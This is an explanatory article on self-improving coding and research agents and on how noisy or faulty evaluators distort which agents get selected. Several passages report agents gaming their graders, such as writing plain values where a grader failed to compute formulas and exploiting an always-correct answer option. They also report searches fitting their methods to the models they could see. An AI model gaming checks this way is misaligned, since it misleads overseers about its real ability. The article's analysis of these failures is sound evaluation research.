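In a self-improving system, the agents that score well also write the next agents, so an error in the evaluator can affect every later version, whereas a buyer who trusts a misleading benchmark score ends up with one unsuitable agent. These systems usually leave the language model unchanged and rewrite the harness around it. Three of them are named after the Gödel machine, an older theoretical idea, and they use different rules to choose which agents to build on. The Darwin version favours high scorers, the Huxley version favours agents whose descendants score well, and the Red Queen version also changes the evaluator during the search.

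### From proofs to test results

Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Goedel Machines* (2003) describes a program that rewrites its own code only when it can prove that the change will improve its expected results. For most changes to a real AI system, nobody can produce such a proof. For example, a new testing tool that seems helpful may confuse some models and make the agent perform worse.

The alternative is to try the change and judge the results. EURISKO, a program from the early 1980s, modified its own problem-solving rules. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026), EURISKO's success depended heavily on a user who interpreted the output and removed unproductive rules. The newer systems use benchmark scores for most of that judgement.

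### An archive that keeps weaker agents

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) starts with a simple coding agent with two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. In each round, the system picks a parent from an archive of agents. The parent studies the logs of its own benchmark attempts, proposes a new feature and adds it to its code. The evaluator then tests the resulting child on coding tasks. The child joins the archive if its code compiles and it can still edit code. Because full evaluations are expensive, each new agent first attempts 10 tasks, and only stronger agents attempt more.

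An agent's chance of becoming a parent rises with its score and falls with the number of children it already has. A simplified version of the rule divides the score by one plus the number of children. An agent that solves 50% of tasks and has four children then gets a weight of 0.10, while an agent that solves 20% and has none gets 0.20, so the weaker agent is twice as likely to be the next parent. Every agent in the archive keeps some chance of being chosen, because a change that doesn't help now may make a later improvement possible.

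After 80 rounds, the score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. In a separate search on Polyglot, a set of programming tasks in several languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had gained better editing tools, ways to manage long contexts and a form of peer review. Both scores come from the benchmarks that guided the searches, so neither is a held-out result, and faults in SWE-bench Verified's tests also affect the score on that benchmark. Zhang and colleagues report, however, that the new features also helped with other models, benchmarks and tasks.

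The full system did better than two reduced versions. In one, the original agent wrote every new agent, so improvements in coding ability could not improve the rewriting. In the other, there was no archive, and each new agent came from the most recent one.

The second comparison doesn't isolate the contribution of weak agents. A search that always continues from its latest version can't go back after a harmful change, so the full system's advantage could come entirely from being able to return to its best earlier agent. A comparison with a search that always builds on the current top scorer would test the value of weak agents more directly.

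Zhang and colleagues also found that an agent could improve a metric without achieving what the metric was there to encourage.

### Judging an agent by its descendants

The Darwin design assumes that an agent that scores higher on coding tasks is also better at rewriting agents, since both are coding work. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (2025), however, reports a mismatch between an agent's benchmark score and its potential for self-improvement, and proposes estimating that potential from the agent's descendants.

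An agent and all its descendants form a clade, a term from evolutionary biology. If the members of agent a's clade have passed S tests and failed F between them, the estimate of its clade metaproductivity (CMP) is

CMP(a) = S/(S + F)

Two invented agents show how this can reverse a choice:

| Agent | Own tests passed | Descendants' tests passed | Own score | CMP estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | 12 of 20 | 15 of 40 | 60% | 45% |
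| Q | 10 of 20 | 26 of 40 | 50% | 60% |

A rule based on the agents' own scores would favour M, and the Huxley rule would favour Q. The system uses Thompson sampling instead of always choosing the highest estimate, because an estimate from a few tests may be wrong. It draws a random plausible success rate for each clade and expands the agent with the highest draw. A clade with few tests has a wide range of plausible rates, so its agent is sometimes expanded even if the clade's average is low.

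The loop also uses its testing budget differently from the Darwin system. Each step either creates one child agent or tests one agent on one task, so it can stop testing a poor agent after a few tasks. The number of agents grows more slowly than the number of tests, and with the usual settings, 1,000 tests allow about 63 agents.

The search uses an agent's descendants only when choosing parents. It selects the final agent by a cautious estimate of each agent's own success rate, the value that the true rate should exceed with 95% probability. An agent that passed 9 of 10 tests gets about 0.64, and one that passed 80 of 100 gets about 0.73. The second agent ranks higher despite its lower pass rate, so using this estimate gives some protection against lucky scores.

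On SWE-bench Verified and Polyglot, the Huxley system outperformed earlier self-improving coding agents and used fewer CPU hours. An agent it evolved on SWE-bench Verified with GPT-5-mini also matched the best officially checked results of human-designed agents when tested on SWE-bench Lite with GPT-5. This result is better evidence of the agent's ability than its score during the search, but SWE-bench Lite is another subset of the same original benchmark, so the tasks are very similar.

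The use of descendants may not explain all of the Huxley system's advantage over earlier systems, because it also allocates tests more efficiently. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) later compared the Huxley and Darwin systems on 60 tasks. The Huxley system scored 88.3% and the Darwin system 86.7%, a difference of one task, but the Huxley search took only a little over a third as long. On this evidence, the Huxley system's main benefit may be speed.

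There is also a theoretical argument for the method. Under certain assumptions, a search with access to every agent's true CMP could behave exactly like Schmidhuber's proof-based machine, but a real search has only estimates from a limited number of tests.

### Whether the highest scorer is the best parent

*Beneath the Surface* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) tests the Huxley premise more directly. It uses the same process to make new versions of several existing agents, then compares how much they improve. The highest-scoring agent did not produce the largest average improvement in any of the four pools of agents tested.

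The result argues against always building on the top scorer, but four pools are too few to show that scores are useless for choosing parents. If each pool had five agents and their scores had no connection with their potential as parents, there would be about a 41% chance that the highest scorer was not the best parent in any of the four pools. If the highest scorer were the best parent in 40% of pools, that chance would still be about 13%.

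The size of the improvement is also only part of the information needed to guide a search. In the earlier example of agents E and F, the agent that gained more still ended with the lower score. Similarly, the parent with the largest improvement may not have the best children. Some high scores are also partly due to luck that the children won't share. Using the top scorer might be reasonable if only one more generation is planned, but there is more reason to try other agents in a longer search.

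Wang and colleagues also examined what a rise in the score consists of. They evolved agents based on GPT-5.4 using four existing methods, each with two harnesses and two benchmarks, one of 97 banking tasks and the other of 89 command-line tasks. They then compared the 16 final agents with the original versions over eight attempts per task.

The average success rate rose for 11 of the 16 agents. But if a task counts as solved when an agent succeeds at least once in eight attempts, every agent solved some tasks that its original version had not and failed on others that the original had solved. One banking agent's success rate rose from 27.4% to 32.6% even though it no longer solved ten tasks that the original had. The number of tasks it solved still rose by three, so it must have solved 13 new ones. A bank that relied on the agent for those ten tasks might well consider the new version worse.

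Some of these gains and losses would appear even if the agent had not changed. An agent with a 10% chance of solving a task per attempt will solve it at least once in eight attempts 57% of the time, so two such evaluations of the same agent would disagree about the task almost half the time. New failures on tasks the agent once solved reliably are much better evidence that a revision broke something.

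Eight of the 11 agents with better average success also cost more per attempt than the originals. Cost per attempt can mislead, however. One improved banking agent solved 56.7% of tasks at least once in four attempts, while its original solved 54.6% at least once in eight, at a higher total cost. Ten of the 16 agents improved on tasks that the evolution process had not used.

Some of the methods also have an admission rule, which decides whether a new agent enters the archive. When Wang and colleagues replayed these decisions on stored agents, stricter rules sometimes discarded useful agents. This somewhat supports the Darwin system's permissive archive.

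### When one strong descendant hides a weak parent

Counting descendants can mislead a search too. The CMP estimate gives every test equal weight, and the system tests promising agents more often, so one strong child can dominate its parent's estimate. Suppose an agent has passed 4 of 20 tests and its child has passed 70 of 100. The parent's CMP estimate is 74/120, or about 62%.

Another agent has passed 11 of 20 tests and has no children. Thompson sampling would choose the weak parent over this agent about 73% of the time. A new version of the weak parent starts from code that lacks the child's improvement, so the search may use a round finding that improvement again. But the parent did produce one strong child and might produce another. A single success isn't enough to tell whether the parent's code is a good starting point or the child's one change happened to work.

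*Organon* (Ahmed, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem. Its system, also called Organon, is an agent that searches for better programs and can rewrite its own search method, including the rule for choosing parent programs. In a hypothetical example, the search keeps expanding one successful family of programs even though each new member improves less. The agent would add a tool that shows how much effort each family has received and how much it has gained, then shift attempts towards neglected families.

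Organon can't change the official evaluator or its total number of attempts, so it has a fixed standard for judging changes to its selection rule, and it can withdraw a rule that doesn't help. On ten tasks from a programming-contest benchmark, it had the best results of the search systems compared. Its average held-out score was 20.5% higher than that of EvoX, which also adapts its search strategy. Ahmed and colleagues let the agent revise many parts at once, so these results don't show how much the choice of parents contributed.

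### Letting the evaluator change

A fixed evaluator can stop being useful as agents improve. In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) evolved an agent that writes scientific papers, using a fixed reviewing agent to judge its work. By the end, the reviewer accepted all 75 of the writer's test papers. Its decisions could no longer show whether another change made the papers better, although it agreed with human decisions on only 78.2% of a separate set of papers.

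The Red Queen system uses the Huxley search but evolves the reviewer along with the writer. The name comes from the biological hypothesis that species must keep adapting because their competitors do. Each agent in the archive is a workspace that contains code for doing a task, code for reviewing that kind of work, and a meta-agent that can edit both.

The search runs in epochs, and the same frozen reviewer grades every agent within an epoch. During the epoch, the search also produces candidate replacements for the reviewer and tests them on an anchor, a fixed set of examples with known answers, such as papers that human reviewers accepted or rejected. At the end of the epoch, a candidate takes over only if its cautious success estimate on the anchor is higher than the current reviewer's. If one does, the system erases every score that depended on the old reviewer but keeps other results,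 such as those from executable tests.

The system erases the old reviewer's scores so that they stop guiding the search. In a control that kept them, the rankings of agents before and after a replacement had a correlation of at least 0.90. With erasure, each replacement changed the ranking much more. Rescoring old agents costs money, so the system allows replacements only after 1, 2, 4, 8 evaluations and so on. Even if it rescored everything at each of these points, it would add at most about two rescored results per evaluation in the search.

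The anchor limits how far the standard can drift. If each reviewer's estimated score on the anchor is within η of its true score, a replacement's true score can be at most 2η below the old reviewer's. With estimates accurate to three percentage points, a mistaken replacement could lower the true score by up to six points. This guarantee covers only what the anchor measures. If the human decisions in the anchor favour fashionable topics, an evolved reviewer may learn to favour them too.

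Iacob and colleagues tried to go beyond the anchor by correcting a specific bias. The reviewer from the fixed-evaluator search accepted AI-written papers at 1.42 to 1.91 times the rate of human ones. In the Red Queen system, the team collected AI-written papers that an outgoing reviewer had accepted and rewarded its possible successors for rejecting them. The new selection score was

score = p₊/2 + p₋/4 + r/4

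Here p₊ is accuracy on papers that humans accepted, p₋ is accuracy on papers that humans rejected, and r is the share of the collected AI-written papers that the reviewer rejects. A reviewer that rejects every paper scores 0.5, the same as one that accepts every paper, so being strict with all papers does not raise the score.

The resulting reviewer accepted 32% of the human papers and 29% to 31% of those from the Red Queen writers. It treated the two groups almost equally, but its overall accuracy was 80%, compared with 88% for the reviewer from the fixed-evaluator search. Humans had accepted half of the papers in the test, and the figures imply that the reviewer rejected about 19 of those 50.

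### The comparison at equal search cost

The fixed-evaluator baseline uses the same kind of search and can also rewrite its own meta-agent, but its evaluator never changes. Iacob and colleagues compared the two systems on held-out tasks. The search cost is the number of tokens needed to find the agent, with written tokens counting five times as much as tokens read:

| Work | Fixed evaluator | Red Queen, closest comparable cost | Red Queen, best agent |
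|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE coding tasks solved | 75.0% (429 million) | Similar score during the search | 82.1% (587 million) |
| Papers accepted by four reviewing agents | 21.8% (42.5 million) | 38.8% (44.6 million) | 40.5% (221.8 million) |
| Average proof score out of 7 | 3.73 (21.5 million) | 3.73 (37.9 million) | 4.33 (88.0 million) |

At similar token use, the Red Queen system had a clear lead only in paper writing. Higher token use alone doesn't explain its later lead in coding, because the fixed-evaluator search went on to use about 2.5 billion tokens without finding a better coding agent.

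The coding lead is small, though. The held-out test has only 28 tasks, so the scores of 82.1% and 75.0% are 23 and 21 tasks solved. Even if the Red Queen agent solved every task that the other agent solved, a difference of two could easily be chance. On 166 held-out Polyglot tasks, the Red Queen agent solved three more (71.7% to 69.9%), and its search used 1.35 to 1.72 times fewer tokens. Each comparison also used only one search per system, and another pair of searches might have ended differently.

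Better reviewing also probably did not produce the lead on DeepSWE. In a July 2026 blog post about their earlier coding results, Iacob and colleagues wrote that the reviewer catches quality problems that the tests miss. But on DeepSWE, every evolved reviewer before the last accepted 82% to 100% of the patches that failed the tests. The winning coder appeared after only three of the 11 replacements, so these reviewers had given the search almost no useful information. The last reviewer was more selective, but it accepted only 35.0% of the patches that passed, along with 20.8% of those that failed.

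Work on the reviewer may also have improved the coder, since 83% of the accepted code changes on DeepSWE affected parts that the two shared. The winning coder's last change let it add new tests while leaving existing ones alone. The fixed-evaluator search found a similar change, so neither the idea nor its benefit depended on an evolving reviewer.

In paper writing, the lead is too large to be a chance result of a small test, but it depends on four automated reviewers, one of which came from the Red Queen search itself. The lead remains without that reviewer, with average acceptance rates of 42.0% and 25.7% at similar cost. However, the reviewers disagree so much that the same writer's acceptance rate ranges from 2% to 81% depending on the reviewer. No human experts judged the papers, and it isn't clear how many a real conference would accept.

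The proof results are mixed. The best Red Queen agent had a higher average score than a human-designed system (4.33 versus 4.07) but earned full marks less often (48.3% versus 55.0%). One of the three graders had evolved in the same search as the agent. Without that grader, the averages are 4.03 for the Red Queen agent, 4.08 for the human-designed system and 3.60 for the fixed-evaluator search.

### The case for a fixed standard

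A fixed evaluator lets a developer compare agents from different generations directly. Developers can't compare the Red Queen system's paper writers across epochs this way, because different reviewers graded them. Iacob and colleagues had to rescore the writers afterwards with a fixed panel, so their case for changing evaluators still depends on a fixed one.

The agents also can't make a fixed standard more lenient, which is most valuable when the standard is nearly perfect, as it is for formal mathematics. Lean is a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. In *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) let agents rewrite their own methods for finding proofs, but not the checker. A separate program rechecks each proof, rejects placeholders for missing steps and prevents an agent from proving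 an easier theorem instead.

Li and colleagues changed the problems rather than the standard. Their search uses 76 problems at three levels of difficulty. When the best agent solves more than 30% of them, the system may replace some problems that every agent in that generation solved. It brings in harder problems once the best agent has solved at least 70% of the current level. This addresses the weaknesses of a fixed set, which can be so hard that almost every agent fails or so easy that almost every agent passes.

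After 15 generations, the team tested agents from this search and from one with fixed problems. The 244 held-out problems were the same for both:

| Agent | Held-out problems solved |
|---|---|
| Original agent | 12.7% |
| Best tested agent from the search with fixed problems | 32.0% |
| Best tested agent from the search with changing problems | 45.1% |

The difference between the two searches is 32 problems, too many to dismiss as luck in the final test. But each search was run only once, so the searches could have differed by luck. An agent from the second generation of the search with changing problems already solved 38.9%, when the problem set had had little opportunity to change. Much of the advantage over the search with fixed problems may therefore have come from an early discovery that had little to do with harder problems.

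The comparison also favoured the changing search because Li and colleagues tested eight of its evolved agents and only two from the fixed search, and testing more agents tends to raise the best result. One of the eight, from the ninth generation, had scored high on the problems used in the search but solved only 11.9% of the held-out ones, slightly less than the original agent. A search score can therefore differ greatly from a held-out result even when the checker is reliable.

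Changing the problems also makes scores harder to compare. Li and colleagues correct for this by running the best agent on both the old and new sets. If it solves 40% of the old set and 32% of the new one, they multiply scores on the new set by 40/32, or 1.25. An agent that solves 30% of the new set then gets an adjusted score of 37.5%.

This correction assumes that the new problems are harder for every agent in the same proportion, so an agent that happens to be good at the new topics will get too much credit. It is also imprecise, because the standard error of a 40% pass rate on 76 problems is about 5.6 percentage points, and multiplying one correction by the next compounds the error. By the end of the search, the total multiplier was 3.17, so an agent that solved 32% of the current problems would have an adjusted score of more than 100%. Li and colleagues were right to use a fixed held-out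 test for their main comparison.

Iacob and colleagues tried a similar change of tasks in robotics. Agents wrote programs that score a simulated robot's movements while it learns to walk. In some searches, obstacles appeared as the search progressed. The agents then wrote scoring programs for jumping, which the searches had not included. All five searches with obstacles led to a robot that could jump, compared with three of the five without. That difference could easily be chance, but five searches per method make this a sounder test than one long run of each.

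These results give stronger support for changing the tasks than for changing the grader. If a reliable checker exists, as it does for Lean proofs, a developer has little reason to replace it and can add harder tasks instead. For work such as scientific writing, which has no such checker, a learned reviewer may be the only practical way to guide a search, but it needs to be checked against human decisions.

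### Improving agents without task scores

Ren, Rong and colleagues instead remove task scores from the search. They give three reasons. Testing every agent on every task takes many attempts, such as 4,800 for 80 agents and 60 tasks. Agents may also adapt to the tasks in the benchmark. And a total score doesn't show which of an agent's changes are worth keeping.

The ELITE system uses a language model to read the current agent's code and propose several specific improvements. It applies each improvement to a separate copy of the current agent, then compares the resulting programs to see which changes complement one another and which overlap or conflict. The model then writes one new agent that combines the compatible changes. Automatic checks test whether the new agent runs and can use its tools. If it fails, ELITE keeps the current agent for the next generation.

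ELITE raised the success rate on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro from 60.0% to 85.6% without testing any of the new agents on tasks during the search. The Darwin system reached 86.7% but its search took 8.8 times as long, and the Huxley system reached 88.3% in 3.2 times as long. ELITE's gain is large, but with only 60 tasks, a score near 86% has a margin of error of about nine points either side, so the test can't show whether leaving out task scores made the final agent slightly worse. OpenAI's audit also found many broken tasks in the benchmark.

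ELITE's agent also scored 73.3% on SWE-bench Verified and 69.3% on Polyglot without further changes, so it can do other coding work. Showing that avoiding task scores reduces overfitting would also require comparing how much each method's agents' scores fall on a new benchmark.

A change can look sensible in the code and still make the agent worse, like the testing tool that confuses its user. ELITE cannot detect this during the search unless the change breaks the program. Still, performance collapsed when Ren, Rong and colleagues removed the automatic checks. ELITE's selection rule also depends on how well a language model can predict the effects of code, so the method may well work better with stronger models.

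ELITE uses no task scores during the search, but the evidence that it works comes from benchmarks, and a developer would still need to test the new agent before releasing it. The developer could use the attempts saved during the search for a better test. Running the old and new agents once each on 500 fresh tasks would take 1,000 attempts, about a fifth of the 4,800 in the earlier example.

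## Selection errors from noisy and simplified evaluators

Suppose a developer builds twenty versions of an agent, each with a true pass rate of 60%, and scores each one on 50 independent tasks. By the usual formula, each score has a standard error of about 6.9 percentage points. On average, the highest of twenty normally distributed values lies 1.87 standard errors above the mean, so the expected top score is

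60% + 1.87 × 6.9 points ≈ 73%

The winner is no better than the other nineteen, and on new tasks it will probably score about 60%. With sixteen times as many independent tasks, the standard error falls to 1.7 points and the expected top score falls to about 63%.

In this example, the developer loses nothing by deploying the winner but overestimates its performance. Now suppose one of the twenty agents has a true pass rate of 70%. With 50 tasks per agent, it ranks first only about 36% of the time, because it has to beat the luckiest of nineteen rivals. With 800 tasks per agent, it almost always ranks first.

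### Why repeating the same tasks helps less

A developer who can't find 750 more tasks might run the same 50 sixteen times instead. As with a single agent's score, this reduces the effect of luck in individual attempts but not in the choice of tasks.

Suppose each agent has a 90% chance of passing half of all possible tasks and a 30% chance of passing the rest, and the agents differ in which tasks suit them. Every agent still has a true pass rate of 60%. If 30 of the 50 tasks in the test happen to suit one agent, it will average about 66%, no matter how many times the developer repeats them. With twenty such agents, running each task sixteen times instead of once lowers the expected top score from 73% to about 68%, and further attempts hardly lower it.

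If all the agents found the same tasks easy, an unusually easy set would raise every score and leave the ranking unchanged. Real agents probably agree only partly on which tasks are easy.

### How a lucky winner stalls a search

In a search for better agents, a lucky score can also affect later rounds, because new candidates have to beat it. In *The Resolution Hypothesis*, Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026) tested whether more careful scoring helps. They used SkillOpt-Lite, a lighter version of SkillOpt that keeps a change to the agent's skills only if it raises the score on validation tasks. They ran 16 independent searches of up to eight rounds, scoring each candidate with 16 validation rollouts instead of one, and tested the final agents with 32 new rollouts per task.

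| Validation rollouts per candidate | Mean final test score | Best agent's test score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.4% | 64.8% |
| 16 | 64.4% | 72.7% |

With one rollout, an ordinary candidate occasionally got a score such as 80% by luck. Later candidates couldn't beat that score, and the search stalled within four rounds.

For example, suppose an agent with a 60% chance of passing each of 18 validation tasks passes 14 of them, or 78%. Such an agent does at least this well about 9% of the time, so at least one of ten such candidates probably will. The search records the score and keeps the agent. A later candidate with a true rate of 70% must then pass at least 15 tasks to replace it, which happens only about 16% of the time. If both agents attempted each task 16 times, the better one would score higher about 99% of the time.

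The extra rollouts multiply the number of validation attempts by sixteen, from 18 to 288 per candidate with 18 tasks. Retesting the current agent alongside each new candidate would take fewer attempts. In the example, one new attempt per task would raise the better candidate's chance of winning from 16% to about two in three. But a candidate ten points worse than the current agent would also win about one time in five.

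Zeng and colleagues give no error bars for this experiment, so the three-point rise in the mean could partly be chance. The best agent's score is the highest of 16 results, so it may also be partly luck. The 32 test rollouts reduce the effect of luck in individual attempts, but an agent may still have benefited from the choice of test tasks.

The team also retested agents from earlier searches on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. The agents had improved by 6.9 to 9.0 points according to the scores recorded during the searches. With eight new rollouts on the same validation tasks, the average change ranged from a gain of 0.4 points to a loss of 3.2, so the original gains were mostly luck.

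### Whether there was anything better to find

A search can also stall because no candidate is an improvement. To check this, Zeng and colleagues had a model write 100 skills and tested each one 16 times on each of ten new tasks. With the best skill, the agent succeeded in 57.5% of attempts, 8.3 percentage points above the average for all 100.

They treat this lead as evidence that the model can write useful skills, but the best of 100 results also benefits from luck. If all the skills were equally good and the agent had a 50% chance on every task, the standard error would be about 4 points and the top skill's expected lead would be about 10 points. If the agent instead had an 80% chance on half the tasks and a 20% chance on the rest, the expected lead would be about 8 points. Luck alone could therefore produce a lead as large as the one observed.

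In a more convincing calculation, they take the best skill for each task and subtract the result that the same procedure would give if all the skills were equally good. This leaves a gain of 3.4 points. So better skills probably existed, but the differences were small enough for a noisy evaluator to miss.

In a second set of 100 skills, a rule that compared two skills on one attempt each picked the better one 49.7% of the time, no better than chance. Language models that read the full record of the attempt did no better. This was a hard test because a single attempt can only pass or fail, so many of the comparisons by result must have been ties. A search that adds up results over 18 tasks has more information, but the Terminal-Bench searches still made little real progress.

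### Choosing between search methods

Developers have the same problem when they compare the methods themselves. Zeng and colleagues collected 171 results from nine papers and found that the new method typically beat its strongest rival by 3.4 points. None of the results included an estimate of variability. When they ran the methods repeatedly, they found that comparing one run of each would pick the best of four methods only 33% of the time on Terminal-Bench, compared with 25% for guessing. On three other benchmarks, the figure was between 51% and 73%.

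The number of runs needed for each method depends on two sources of variation. Let σ be the standard deviation of repeated scores for one finished agent, and τ the standard deviation in true quality among agents from separate runs of a method. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of Δ points at the usual 5% level, a developer needs

N = 2 × (2.80/Δ)² × (τ² + σ²)

runs of each method. On Terminal-Bench, the typical combined standard deviation is 4.1 points, so a gap of 3.4 points requires 23 runs per method.

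Testing each finished agent many times reduces only σ. On Terminal-Bench, where most of the variation comes from testing, this would reduce the number of runs required from 23 to about three. On ALFWorld, a benchmark of simulated household tasks, the number would fall only from 19 to nine, because agent quality varies more between runs of the same method.

### The same outputs with three evaluators

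An evaluator can also improve its choices by examining better evidence. *Verify by Doing* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that revises both an agent and its evaluator while working on a single task, without seeing the benchmark's score. For example, the first evaluator for a budget spreadsheet checks the labels and headers, and a revised one reads the expenses and revenue and recalculates the totals.

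To test the evaluators separately from the agents, Lin and colleagues took 600 office tasks from AutomationBench and collected six outputs for each. Three evaluators then chose one output per task from the same six:

| Evaluator | Chosen outputs that passed | Average partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| Initial evaluator | 31.2% | 67.4% |
| Adapted from the Red Queen system | 33.4% | 68.5% |
| Final evaluator from *Verify by Doing* | 35.8% | 69.8% |

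The figures are averages over three runs. The difference between the first and last evaluators is about 28 tasks, all from choosing better among existing outputs. The full system, which also improves the agent, reached 37.0%. Better selection alone therefore produced most of the full system's 5.8-point advantage over the initial evaluator.

The middle result doesn't show how well the original Red Queen system would perform, because Lin and colleagues replaced its labelled anchor examples with judgments based on what the evaluators could observe during the task.

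Better evidence helps only if the evaluator interprets it correctly. In one finance task, the evaluator treated a file's timestamp as a business date and chose an output that failed. The models that do the work, check it and review the checks may also make the same errors of interpretation.

### A small task set that fits six models too well

Using fewer tasks can also make testing affordable, provided they give nearly the same scores as the full set. For their speed benchmark, Aggarwal and colleagues chose 50 of 295 OSWorld tasks whose mix of agent results was similar to that of the full set. They checked the method by leaving out one agent at a time, choosing tasks using the other agents' results, and comparing the missing agent's scores on the subset and the full set. They required a rank correlation of at least 0.95 at the chosen subset size and at sizes one task larger and one task smaller,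 to guard against a size that worked only by luck.

In a separate experiment, the researchers asked a coding agent to find a better selection method. The agent had results from six models on 107 tasks from OSWorld 2.0. Each method had to choose 32 tasks and use them to predict a model's score on all 107. After each proposal, the agent was told the average prediction error when each of the six models was left out in turn. They kept a seventh model's results hidden from the agent throughout.

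| Measure | Error at the start | Error at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Six models used in the search | 2.43 points | 0.01 points |
| Hidden seventh model | 3.90 points | 4.00 points |

Over 34 proposals, the search almost eliminated the error visible to the agent, but predictions for the hidden model did not improve. Each check left out one model, but the agent used the results of all six checks to revise its next method, so it gradually fitted its methods to those models.

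One hidden model is too few to estimate the typical error for new models, but it is enough to show that 0.01 was far too optimistic. More rollouts from the original six models would have made their scores more precise, but would not have shown how the chosen tasks work for other models. A developer who trims a benchmark this way needs to check the trimmed version on new agents, preferably ones that work differently from those used to choose the tasks.

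### Evaluators designed by agents

In *EvalResearchBench*, by Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), agents had to build an evaluator that reproduced how established benchmarks score and rank models in coding, professional work and reasoning. Each agent had three hours, $100 for its own reasoning and $100 for test runs, and its evaluator needed at least 100 questions. The agent could test four models and see their scores on six benchmarks. The researchers then froze the evaluator, ran it on those four models and nine others, and compared the results with the six visible benchmarks and eight hidden ones.

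They measured agreement in two ways. One is the share of model pairs that the evaluator ranks in the same order as the benchmark. The other compares the scores themselves, with 100 for a perfect match and zero for an evaluator that gives every model the same score.

| Designer | Score agreement, visible benchmarks | Score agreement, hidden benchmarks | Pairs in the right order, all benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
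| Claude Fable 5.1 | 23.4 | 20.9 | 67.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 21.0 | 24.2 | 69.5% |
| Grok 4.7 | 17.8 | 26.1 | 74.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 16.6 | 19.1 | 74.6% |
| Random sample of 120 public tasks | 9.3 | 16.0 | 68.3% |

Fable's evaluator matched the visible benchmarks' scores best but came fourth on the hidden ones. The evaluator that ordered pairs most accurately still got about a quarter of them wrong. No evaluator could have ordered more than 91% of the pairs correctly, because the benchmarks order some pairs differently.

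The random sample was a strong baseline. People chose how many questions to take from each of 16 sources, and the questions were then drawn at random. When Zhang and colleagues compared the evaluators on the same models, only four of eight agent-built evaluators ordered more pairs correctly than this sample. Each designer model had only one attempt, so small differences between designers mean little.

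Some of the agent-built evaluators cut off answers before they were complete, so a model that explains its reasoning at length could lose points for the length of its answers. Some used up their testing budget, and one designed by Claude Fable 5 was missing 19 of its 39 scores as a result.

In other evaluators, a few heavily weighted questions dominated a score. Suppose five out of 100 questions carry half the weight. If the questions are equally variable, the total is as noisy as an average of 19 equally weighted questions. More rollouts could reduce some of this noise, but they wouldn't make the five questions more representative.

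### When more runs make the wrong choice more likely

More runs can even make selection worse if the grader rewards the wrong thing. Suppose agent X has a true pass rate of 60%, but a fault in the grader adds eight percentage points to its score. Agent Y has a true pass rate of 65% and gets no such boost. With 50 independent tasks each, Y scores higher about 38% of the time, because chance sometimes outweighs the fault. With 800 tasks each, Y scores higher about 10% of the time.

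Zeng and colleagues found such faults behind many of the largest gains from search methods. On SpreadsheetBench, the grader did not calculate formulas, so it treated every cell containing one as empty. Agents gained about 30 points by writing plain values instead. On LiveMathematicianBench, 85 of the 177 questions included an option stating that a stronger result could be proven, and that option was always correct, so an agent could answer all 85 correctly without doing any mathematics.

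When a search had gained more than three points, the researchers added a one-sentence instruction to the original agent. This typically recovered 90% of the gain. When they repaired the graders that had exploitable faults, the median gain fell from 17.6 points to 0.8. Some real improvements remained, including 5.5 to 7.6 points on HotpotQA, where agents had learned to search for information more effectively.

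Noise makes these faults a bigger problem, because a search can miss many small improvements but still find a trick that works on most tasks. All eight SkillOpt-Lite searches with one small model found the plain-value trick while it was worth 30 points. After the repair, it was still worth about six points, because the new software couldn't calculate some formulas. Six points is only two or three of the 39 validation tasks, and two of 12 newly evolved agents wrote plain values.

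An evaluator can also be wrong without any random error. In *VeriEvolve* (Li, Yuksel and colleagues, 2026), agents write programs that check whether another agent has correctly organised a set of files. The programs agreed with the benchmark's checker on all 141 test cases generated for them, but on only 113 of 122 results that agents later produced. In three of the nine errors, the programs accepted an incorrect result. The programs are deterministic, so running them again on the same files would give the same wrong verdict.

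Although the programs were imperfect, a search guided by them raised the number of tasks that GLM-5.2 solved from 6 to 18 out of 30, according to the benchmark's checker. The system then compared the three wrongly accepted results with correct ones from a stronger model and revised the programs to reject the wrong ones.

But the researchers needed the benchmark's checker to find those three errors, and a company with a new kind of task usually doesn't have one. People would have to check a random sample of the accepted work instead. If one accepted result in seven is wrong, as it was for GLM-5.2, a sample of 20 has about a 95% chance of containing at least one error.
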